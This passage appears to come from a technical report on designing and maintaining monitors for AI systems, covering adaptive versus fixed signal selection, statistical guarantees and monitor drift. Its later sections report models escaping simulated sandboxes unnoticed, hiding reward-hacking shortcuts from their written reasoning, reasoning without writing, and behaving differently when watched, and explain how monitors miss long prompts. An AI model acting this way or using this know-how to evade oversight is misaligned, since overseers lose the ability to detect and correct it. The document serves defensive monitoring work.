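With only two or three stages, an operator can work backwards from the last stage instead of using the greedy rule. Liu and colleagues use this approach in their proof for cascades. Suppose catching a case of misbehaviour is worth 1 and running the reader costs 0.01 on the same scale. Running the reader on every case isn't worthwhile, because it gains only 0.0009 per case. After a suspicious probe score, it gains 0.045, for a net benefit of 0.035. If the probe finds 1% of cases suspicious, being able to run the reader on them is worth $0.01\times0.035 = 0.00035$ per case. The probe is therefore worth running if it costs less than that, even though it catches nothing by itself.

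## What fixed and adaptive designs each guarantee

The best adaptive design is worth at least as much as the best fixed one, and the adaptivity gap measures how much more it is worth at the same budget:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[f(S(\pi,\phi),\phi)\big]}{\max_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[f(S,\phi)\big]}.$$

In the example with two probes and two readers, the best adaptive policy averaged 8.54 and the best fixed set averaged 7.7, a gap of 1.11 when measured as a ratio. Most theorems give the largest gap in a class of problems, so the gap in an operator's problem may be much smaller. Nobody appears to have measured it for a working AI monitor.

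### When the results don't matter

In a linear model with a normal prior and normal noise, the gap is exactly 1 if the operator wants a precise estimate and already knows the noise variances. If $M_0$ is the prior information, the uncertainty that remains after reading the signals in $S$ is the covariance matrix

$$\Big(M_0+\sum_{i\in S}\frac{x_ix_i^\top}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The scores don't appear in this formula. Golovin and Krause note the same for temperature sensors, where the remaining uncertainty depends on which sensors report but not on the temperatures. An adaptive policy might read different sets in different cases, but each set is worth the same as if it had been fixed in advance, so the policy's average value can't exceed the value of the best of those sets. In Golovin and Krause's sensor experiment, adapting could help only because sensors sometimes failed.

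This result no longer holds if the operator only needs to know whether a trace's risk exceeds an alarm threshold. A first score far below the threshold can make further reading pointless, while a score close to it makes further reading worthwhile. Both scores leave the same variance, but the one close to the threshold leaves much more doubt about whether the risk exceeds it.

### When the gap is a small constant

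Suppose investigators have 100 questions about an incident and can run 200 checks. Each check settles its question with probability one half, independently of the others. The best fixed plan runs two checks per question and settles 75 questions on average. An adaptive plan keeps checking one question until it is settled and then moves on to the next, which settles about 97 on average, or roughly 1.3 times as many.

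Less reliable checks make the gap larger. If each check works with probability $1/n$ and the investigators can afford $n$ per question, the fixed plan leaves a share $(1-1/n)^n$ of the questions open. That share approaches $1/e$, or 37%, as $n$ grows, while the adaptive plan still settles nearly all of them if there are many questions. The gap therefore approaches

$$\frac{1}{1-1/e} = \frac{e}{e-1} \approx 1.58.$$

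*Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) proves that the gap can't exceed this figure when the results are independent, the value function is monotone and submodular, and the operator can read at most $k$ signals. The same bound holds under matroid constraints, which include rules such as "at most one signal from each group". *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization* (2015) notes that the proof uses a stronger form of monotonicity than usual. Under this form, each result is a number, and a higher number must never lower the value.

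Under these conditions, an operator who chooses all the signals in advance can get almost the same worst-case guarantee as one who looks at results along the way. Adaptive greedy selection of $k$ signals reaches at least 63% of the best adaptive value. Ordinary greedy selection reaches 63% of the best fixed value, which is itself at least 63% of the best adaptive value, so it guarantees 40% of the best adaptive value. But Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give a more elaborate method that finds a fixed set worth nearly 63% of the best adaptive value.

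In practice, checks often use different amounts of the budget or must follow rules about order, such as capturing a layer before running a probe on it. *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla, 2016) proves that the gap is at most 3 under all such constraints, provided that an operator who may run a sequence of checks may also stop partway through it. *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (Bradac, Singla and Zuzic, 2019) lowers the bound to 2 and shows that no smaller bound holds for constraints this general. It also allows checks with many possible results, such as scores, instead of only success and failure.

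The proof turns an adaptive policy into a fixed set. The operator simulates one run of the policy, drawing results from their true probabilities, and notes which signals the policy read. The operator then reads those signals in the real case, regardless of the results. Bradac and colleagues prove that this gives at least half of the policy's value on average, so at least one fixed set must do that well. In the example with two probes and two readers, the simulation selects A, B and C 70% of the time and A and D 30% of the time. Those sets are worth 7.7 and 7, so the method averages 7.49, or 88% of the adaptive policy's 8.54.

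The bounds are of limited use for monitoring because they require independent results. In a cascade, the operator runs the probe because its score helps predict what the reader will find, so the results are not independent.

The value must also never fall as the operator reads more signals. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that the gap between adaptive and fixed designs has no upper limit without that condition. Gupta and colleagues prove a limit of 40 for submodular functions whose value can fall, but in their version the operator can discard unhelpful results after seeing them.

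### When the gap is large

Fixed plans can fail almost completely if partial success is worthless. Suppose the investigators have 400 checks for their 100 questions and need every answer. A fixed plan that gives each question four checks leaves any one question open with probability 1/16, so it answers all of them with probability $(15/16)^{100}$, or about 0.16%. An adaptive plan needs about 200 checks on average and almost never runs out of checks. Gupta and colleagues use a similar example to show that the gap between the two plans can grow exponentially. If each answer had a separate value, the fixed plan would settle about 94 questions, and the adaptive plan would do only about 1.07 times as well.

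Adaptive reading is also better for searching a log. Suppose an agent's log has 1,024 steps, and a configuration file was correct at the start, became wrong at some step, and stayed wrong. Checking the file's state after step 512 shows which half of the log contains the mistake, and each further check halves what remains. Ten checks find the exact step, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

To locate a mistake in a 1,024-step log, a plan fixed in advance needs 1,023 checks, one after every step except the last. If it left out the check after step 300, it couldn't distinguish a mistake at step 300 from one at step 301. Golovin and Krause prove that the ratio of the checks a fixed plan needs to those an adaptive plan needs grows at least in proportion to $n/\log n$ for a log of $n$ steps. Their objective is adaptive submodular, so adaptive submodularity, the condition that makes adaptive greedy selection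 work well, doesn't make fixed plans work well.

This ratio compares the number of checks each design needs. How much more useful the adaptive search is depends on what the investigators want. Ten checks fixed in advance would guarantee finding the exact step for only 10 of the 1,024 possible positions, so an adaptive search is about 100 times as likely to succeed. But ten evenly spaced checks would still narrow the mistake down to about 93 steps, which might be few enough for a person to read.

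The adaptive search depends on the checks being accurate and the fault persisting once it appears. If each check independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only about 60% of the time, and an early error sends the search into the wrong half of the log. If the file was wrong for a while, then correct, then wrong again, the search might find only one of the mistakes. A complete set of checks would make investigators much more likely to notice either problem.

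Investigators can also search in a few rounds. Thirty-one evenly spaced checks narrow 1,024 steps to 32, and 31 more find the exact step. This uses 62 checks instead of 10, but investigators wait for results only twice.

### Estimates from adaptively chosen data

Adaptive designs complicate statistics even when they help reviewers find more misbehaviour. Suppose reviewers compare two groups of traces, each with a true problem rate of 50%. They review one trace from each group, then a third from the group that looks worse, tossing a coin if the groups tie. The problem rate they record for each group averages 43.75%. This is too low because a group that looks bad by chance is more likely to get another review, which can correct the impression, than a group that looks clean by chance.

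Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues simulated a larger version in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021), with 1,000 measurements of two options that had the same true average. Their rule mostly measured whichever option looked better so far, with an exploration rate of 10%. Over 5,000 repetitions, the estimation errors did not follow the normal distribution that ordinary confidence intervals assume, even after scaling by the usual standard error. The share of measurements each option received also varied widely between repetitions. Ordinary intervals work for large samples if the information matrix approaches a predictable value, and a fixed design meets that condition automatically.

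The problem can get worse as the number of unknown weights, $d$, increases. With a fixed design, the average squared error in one chosen weight equals its usual variance. Khamaru and colleagues prove that for some adaptive rules, no estimator can keep the squared error below a constant times $d\log n$ times that variance after $n$ measurements. Ignoring the logarithm, the error itself is therefore larger than under a fixed design by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. This factor applies to a single weight. A joint confidence region for all $d$ weights already has a radius proportional to $\sqrt d$ under a fixed design, and *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026) says adaptivity increases that radius by a further factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$.

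An operator can reduce the extra error from adaptive selection by adapting less. In *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models*, Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) study designs that choose only $k$ of the $d$ features in response to earlier results and leave the others to vary at random. The factor of $d$ in the squared error then falls to $k$. If a rule reacts to two features out of 100, the factor is 2 instead of 100.

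Self-normalised intervals remain valid for any adaptive rule. They get their name because they scale the error by the information in the data actually collected. After $t$ measurements, let $V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i\le t} x_ix_i^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilises the estimate. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) shows that, with probability $1-\delta$, the error in the prediction for a trace with features $x$ is at most

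$$\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}\ \left(R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,\|\theta\|\right),$$

where $R$ measures the size of the noise. The first factor is roughly the ordinary standard error for noise of size 1. An ordinary 95% interval multiplies it by $1.96R$, while this one multiplies it by the expression in brackets. Suppose $R$, $\lambda$ and the length of $\theta$ are all 1, no feature vector is longer than 1, and there are 10,000 measurements. The multiplier is then at most 5.8 for two weights and 22.6 for 100, so the intervals can be about 3 and 12 times as wide as ordinary ones. In return, they hold for every trace and after every measurement at once.

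Narrower intervals are possible in some settings. Khamaru and colleagues correct the ordinary estimate using weights that depend only on earlier data, which restores normal intervals for large samples under fairly mild conditions. An operator estimating how common misbehaviour is can avoid the bias by weighting each record by the inverse of its sampling probability. This works even if the operator adjusts the probabilities in response to earlier results, as long as every probability is known and above zero.

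### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

Deciding when to stop is also a choice based on results. Suppose an operator tests for a change after each of ten equal batches, using a 5% significance level, and stops at the first significant result. If nothing has changed, the operator will still report a change about 19% of the time.

A confidence sequence prevents this by giving an interval after every observation, with a stated probability that all the intervals contain the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns tests of claims about how AI models work internally, gives a simple version for averages of numbers between 0 and 1. After $n$ observations, the interval extends on either side of the average by

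$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

The $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the chance that any of the intervals is wrong is at most $\delta$. At 95% confidence, the interval after 1,000 observations is ±9.5 percentage points. The same type of interval would be ±4.3 points if the operator had committed to looking only once, then.

Other methods are based on betting. Suppose an operator wants to show that less than 1% of unflagged traces contain misbehaviour. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each randomly chosen trace multiplies it by

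$$1+\lambda(0.01-Z),$$

where $Z$ is 1 for misbehaviour and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ (now the size of the bet) is between 0 and 1. If the true rate is 1% or more, the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for systems that run continuously, then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20. The operator can therefore stop as soon as the gambler has 20 units and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

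With $\lambda = 1$, this takes 302 clean traces in a row, three more than a fixed sample needs. But a single bad trace loses 99% of the money, and recovering it takes 463 more clean traces. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the operator needs 601 clean traces, but a bad one adds only 137.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that an AI system's next session will fail in a way testers have not yet seen. Their method averages over many bet sizes, so the operator doesn't have to choose one. In a test on real coding-agent sessions, with an AI judge's labels treated as correct, the bound held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of trials, against a target of 95%. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the probability was below 10%. When an imperfect labeller screened the sessions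 and testers audited a random selection, this took only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions.

The method still works if testers oversample suspicious tasks, as long as every task keeps a known minimum chance of selection. Drawing one task in ten at random from ordinary traffic ensures this, and no task then needs a weight above 10. Every true failure must also have some chance of being audited, even if the labeller considers it harmless. Otherwise the labeller could keep missing the same kind of failure, and the bound would never reflect it.

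### A million tasks a day

An operator faces the same problem when using a probe to choose which tasks to read. Suppose an AI system handles a million tasks a day, 1,000 of which involve misbehaviour. A language-model reader can examine 100,000 tasks and recognises 80% of the misbehaviour in them. Only the reader can raise an alarm.

If the operator picks a tenth of tasks at random, the reader examines 100 of the bad tasks and catches 80. If the operator instead picks the tenth that a probe ranks highest, and that tenth contains 90% of the misbehaviour, the reader examines 900 bad tasks and catches 720. That is nine times as many, far above the limits of 1.58 and 2. Those limits apply only when results are independent, and here the probe's and reader's results both depend on whether the task is bad.

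Now suppose all 1,000 bad tasks are of a new kind that scores low on the probe. The operator who relies on the probe catches none of them and cannot tell from the reader's results that it is missing them. If the operator reserved 10,000 of the reads for tasks drawn at random from all traffic, it would catch about 8 of the bad tasks a day.

| How the operator uses 100,000 reads | Caught on an ordinary day | Caught if all 1,000 are of the new kind |
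|---|---|---|
| All random | 80 | 80 |
| All on the probe's top-ranked tasks | 720 | 0 |
| 90,000 top-ranked, 10,000 random | at least about 650 | 8 |

The figure of 650 is based on the assumption that misbehaviour is spread evenly through the top tenth. A good probe would rank more of it near the top, so giving up the lowest-ranked 10,000 reads would mean missing less misbehaviour.

Catching eight cases a day does little to stop the new kind of misbehaviour, but it is enough for the operator to learn that it exists and retrain the probe. If only 10 tasks a day involve this misbehaviour, the random reads would catch one every 12 or 13 days. The 10,000 random reads would also produce about 100 false alarms a day if the reader wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks. And if the reader doesn't recognise the new kind at all, random reading won't help unless people examine some of the same tasks.

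### Delay, cost and audit

A fixed design can run all its monitors at once, so it takes only as long as the slowest one. An adaptive design has to wait for one result before choosing the next signal. Suppose a probe takes 10 milliseconds, a reader takes 2 seconds, and the system holds each action until monitoring finishes. Running both monitors at once on every action delays each one by 2 seconds. A cascade that runs the probe first and sends 5% of actions on to the reader delays most actions by 10 milliseconds and the rest by 2.01 seconds, for an average of 0.11 seconds. But with four such readers in sequence, the longest delay would be over 8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds if they all ran at once.

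The total cost of a fixed design is easy to predict from the number of tasks, but a cascade with a fixed threshold costs more when suspicious traffic increases. The operator can cap the number of reads, as in the million-task example, but the threshold then has to rise on busy days, and some tasks that would normally have been read go unread.

An investigator needs the signals and the exact monitor versions to reproduce a fixed design's decision. Reproducing an adaptive design's decision also requires the intermediate scores, the thresholds and any random draws. If the threshold is 0.2, a task that scores 0.1999 passes, while a nearly identical one that scores 0.2001 goes to the reader. An auditor may reasonably ask why two such similar tasks have very different records.

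Auditors can inspect a fixed design as a list of signals. An adaptive policy that reads ten yes-or-no signals, choosing each one based on the results so far, can have 1,023 decision points. Gupta and colleagues note that the best policy may be too large to store or too hard to compute. A two-stage cascade avoids most of this difficulty because an auditor has only one or two thresholds to check.

If the reader checks only the tasks that the probe flags, the operator can't learn what the reader would have found in the rest. Keeping only flagged traces has the same drawback.

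### Combining the two designs

A fixed set makes sense for signals that the operator has to record before a task begins, for decisions that can't wait for several stages, and for operators with too few labelled cases to set thresholds reliably. Adaptive reading is most useful when misbehaviour is rare, a signal that takes few resources to read ranks it well, and the next signal takes many more. It also often suits investigations, because each result narrows down where to look next.

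Many operators will find both sets of conditions in the same system, so it seems sensible to combine the designs. A fixed core would record the text, tool calls and network log of every task and run a probe on each task. The reader would then examine the tasks with the most suspicious scores, along with a random share chosen regardless of score. For the random share, the operator would save every available signal and each task's probability of selection. No published experiment appears to have compared this combination with a purely fixed or purely adaptive AI monitor at the same budget.

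The size of the random share depends on how rare a problem the operator wants to discover, and how soon. Suppose a new kind of misbehaviour occurs $b$ times among $N$ tasks a day, and the reader recognises a share $\rho$ of it. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one case within $T$ days, the operator needs about

$$r = \frac{3N}{b\,\rho\,T}$$

random reads a day. For a kind that occurs 100 times among a million tasks, a reader with 80% recall would need about 5,400 random reads a day to find it within a week. For one that occurs 10 times a day, it would need about 54,000, more than half of the budget in the example. An operator worried about misbehaviour that rare would probably do better to look for a signal that detects it directly.

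## Checking the design in use and choosing again

An operator chooses signals using labelled cases from one model and one period of traffic. Later, users may start pasting in whole code repositories, or the developer may replace the model with one that writes down less of its reasoning. Either change makes the estimate of $f(S)$ used to choose the signals out of date, along with the certified alarm thresholds.

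### Failures that reduce the number of alarms

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks placed among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts in that test averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor missed and the share of ordinary prompts it wrongly flagged.

| Monitor | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
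|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Same design, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

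The averaged probe fails on long prompts because the other tokens dilute the harmful request's score. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score 0. The average is 2.5 in a 400-token prompt but about 0.001 in a 900,000-token prompt. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but the longer a harmless prompt is, the more likely it is to contain a token that scores high by accident.

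An operator would notice the second failure within hours, because 44% of long harmless prompts would raise an alarm. The first failure is much harder to see, because the averaged probe raised fewer false alarms on long prompts than on short ones. An operator who tracked only alarms might think the monitor had improved.

The activations still contained the evidence, since an attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the attacks. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, separate the value of a signal from the quality of its monitor more directly. They trained a probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect role-played deception, and its AUROC on three other deception data sets was between 0.61 and 0.87. Probes trained on the same layer with examples from those data sets reached 0.87 to 0.95. An operator who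 dropped the layer because of the first probe's results would have discarded a good signal.

Yoo and Skapars also used greedy selection to find which parts of the layer carried over to new data. From a pool of 100 directions in the activations, they repeatedly added the one that most improved results on a new data set. On the two harder data sets, a probe trained only on role-play improved from 0.71 to 0.93 with an average of 15 directions, and from 0.61 to 0.83 with an average of 14. This search needed labels from the new data. When a language model instead chose directions without those labels, using descriptions of what they seemed to represent, it recovered 78% of the first improvement but only 25% of the second.

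### Recording every signal for a few tasks

To find out whether the chosen set still works, the operator needs some tasks for which every candidate signal is available:

1. Before each task starts, decide at random, with a small fixed probability, whether to record all the candidates.
2. Score the recorded tasks with the monitors in use and with a monitor that reads every candidate, at the same false-positive rate.
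3. Remove each chosen signal in turn and measure how much recall falls.
4. Compare the results with limits written down when the set was chosen.

No developer appears to have published results from this procedure on an AI monitor, so the numbers here are invented. If recording and scoring every candidate signal costs 20 times as much as the chosen set, doing it for 0.5% of tasks adds $0.005 \times 19$, or 9.5%, to the monitoring bill.

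If one task in 1,000 is bad, 10,000 fully recorded tasks include about ten bad ones, too few to compare two sets of signals. The operator can add staged cases, in which testers get the model to misbehave. These have to be new runs of the current model, because an old transcript contains an earlier model's output. The operator still needs the randomly selected tasks to measure false alarms on real traffic and, with human review, to find misbehaviour that nobody thought to stage.

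Suppose that, of 200 staged cases, both sets catch 150, only the full set catches 24, only the chosen set catches 4, and neither catches 22. Recall is 87% for the full set and 77% for the chosen one. If $n_V$ and $n_S$ are the numbers that only the full set and only the chosen set catch, the difference and its standard error are

$$\hat d = \frac{n_V-n_S}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_V+n_S-\frac{(n_V-n_S)^2}{n}}.$$

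The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5. Testing the two sets on separate groups of 200 cases would give a standard error of 3.8, so it is better to run both sets on the same cases.

A gap of 10 points isn't a fault in itself, because the operator gave up some recall to stay within the budget. If the gap was 9 points when the operator chose the set, little has changed. When recall has fallen, the operator can retrain the monitors on the signals already in use and see what happens:

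| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining restores recall | The monitors are out of date | Keep the signals and replace the monitors |
| Retraining fails, but the full set still does well | The chosen signals have lost value | Select again |
| The full set does badly too, even after retraining | No candidate reveals enough | Look for new signals |

### Removing one signal at a time

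The current contribution of signal $s$ is

$$h_s = f(S)-f(S\setminus\{s\}),$$

where the monitor that reads the smaller set gets its own training and threshold. In the earlier example with a budget of 8, the chosen set contained two probes, an action reader and a network rule. Removing the action reader lowers the set's value by 18.5 points. The losses are 10.0 points for the late-layer probe, 8.3 for the mid-layer probe and 4.9 for the network rule. The network rule also contributes least per unit of cost, so it is the first candidate for replacement.

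These losses apply to removing one signal at a time. Removing both probes lowers the value by 27.7 points, although their separate losses add up to only 18.3. With diminishing returns, the joint loss can never be smaller than the sum, because each signal is worth at least as much once the other is gone. Two near-duplicates may each have a loss close to zero, but an operator who dropped both would lose the information they share. The operator should therefore repeat the test after removing each signal.

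In a cascade, the test has to rerun the whole policy at the same budget. A probe that only selects what a reader examines never raises an alarm, so counting alarms would make it appear to have no value. In the example with a million tasks a day, removing the probe would cut the cases caught from 720 to 80.

The closest published equivalent is OpenAI's 2025 comparison of monitors that read an agent's reasoning, its actions or both. Operators can repeat much of it on later models because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the data sets, the scoring code, and a filter that makes the intervention tests less sensitive to noise.

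### Setting the trigger

An operator who decides whether a drop is serious after seeing the results can easily explain away a bad month. A rule fixed in advance prevents that, but it has to be stricter than a single test at a 5% significance level because the operator will apply it many times.

Suppose the chosen set had a recall of 80% and the operator runs 200 new staged cases a month. One possible rule is to investigate if the monitors catch 145 or fewer. If recall is still 80%, the rule triggers in about 0.7% of months, or at least once in about 8% of years. If recall has fallen to 70%, the rule has about an 80% chance of triggering in the first month and a 96% chance within two. The 154 cases caught in the earlier example wouldn't trigger it.

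Some events should trigger a check and can be detected without labels: a new model version, a new tool, a rewritten system prompt, or a rise in the share of inputs longer than any in the calibration data. Tracking that share would have given warning of the long-prompt failure before any attack got through.

### Moving to a new model version

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model. A new model may have a different number of layers or represent the same information along different directions, so the old weights may not work on it. Developers normally collect new labels and train another probe.

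Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested a way to reuse the old one. They run a fixed collection of examples, called anchors, through both models. For each new case $x$, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector $g(x)$ and measure its angle to the vector of each anchor $a_i$:

$$R_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}\right).$$

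With 600 anchors, every case becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore also be used on another's. The new model has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label its outputs.

For safety monitoring, Bakker and Louizos used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether a separate safety classifier would label a response unsafe. The researchers treated each model in turn as the target and used tests on the other five to choose which probe to transfer. On one data set, the transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for probes trained on the target. On the other, the figures were 0.836 and 0.875. The transferred probes therefore kept 81% and 90% of the target-trained probes' advantage over chance.

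Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes kept at least 85% on average across all their tasks, but the results varied widely. For predicting the correct answers to general-knowledge questions, the figure was 99% on one data set and 58% on another. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe could still read the property in the target model, so a failed transfer doesn't mean that the activations are no longer useful.

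Most of these tests moved probes between different models, which is probably a bigger change than a routine update. Bakker and Louizos also tested updates and found that anchored probes held up better than standard ones. An operator could set a new threshold for a transferred probe on harmless traffic, then use that probe while collecting labels for a new one.

The method needs data from every layer, which matters to an operator who has budgeted for only one. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, comparing one token with 600 anchors takes about 157 million operations. That is roughly 19,000 times as many as a single-layer linear probe needs, but only about 1% of the model's own computation.

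### Reasoning that reveals less

Retraining a monitor can't recover evidence that a signal no longer contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. By December, however, the UK's AI Security Institute was reporting in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) added that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. The institute's earlier assessment, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.), drew on 25 expert interviews and had appeared only that May.

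According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the reasoning can be relied on to find evidence only when the model needs to write something down, and a model can now solve much harder problems without doing so.

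Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. The results show that the reasoning could become less informative, but they don't measure how much recall an operator has already lost.

Shifting the budget from monitoring reasoning to monitoring actions may not solve the problem. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures leave out the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. They also depend on both escaping and going unnoticed, so they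 don't measure the monitor's recall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. The operator should therefore record the random share in the background, without changing the prompt or the tools.

OpenAI's November study linked better pretraining to better reasoning without writing, which suggests that the value of written reasoning will keep declining even if nobody makes a mistake. Some architecture changes have the same effect as better pretraining, and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Developers pursue most of these changes for other reasons, so operators should expect to re-estimate the value of written reasoning with each major model.

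But the decline isn't uniform across models. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the test didn't exist yet.

When a model's reasoning reveals less than it used to, an operator can sometimes recover part of the lost information by switching to a smaller model that reasons at length. OpenAI's 2025 comparison found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model then uses more compute, and the extra compute is effectively spent on monitoring.

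### Training against a signal

The value of a signal can also fall because a developer uses it in training. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor raises an alarm. The average penalty is proportional to

$$\Pr(\text{alarm}) = \Pr(Y=1)\,R + \Pr(Y=0)\,F,$$

where $R$ is the monitor's recall and $F$ its false-positive rate. Training can reduce the penalty by making misbehaviour rarer, which is what the developer wants. It can also reduce it by lowering $R$, so that the model misbehaves as often as before but the signal no longer reveals it. The number of alarms falls either way.

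Google found an example in one of its own training runs. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, uses the run to estimate the effect of applying training pressure directly to written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score instead of doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

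A monitor that can catch only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have had a recall of at most 88.8% at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a modest improvement, from 89 to 80, while the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

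The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning was the cause.

In a similar case, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded written reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability. Its policy is still to avoid grading models' reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that this signal might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

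The two cases suggest that the damage depends on how strong the pressure is and how long it lasts, so a developer can't look up the loss in advance. In the selection problem, the value of a set of signals $S$ is $f(S;\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. Training the model against the signals in a set $T$ changes the weights to $\theta_T, so earlier estimates of $f(S;\theta)$ may be wrong for $f(S;\theta_T)$. The error is likely to be largest for signals that are in both $S$ and $T$. Greedy selection makes this overlap more likely, because the signals that are most useful for monitoring also look the most useful for training.

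Reading a signal while the model is in use doesn't change the weights. But if a developer removes flagged traces from the next model's training data, the remaining misbehaviour is the kind the monitor missed, and the next model may learn from it. A developer can reduce this problem by reserving some signals for monitoring and never using them to train the model or filter its data. Training changes the whole network, so reserved signals can still become less useful and belong in the removal tests too.
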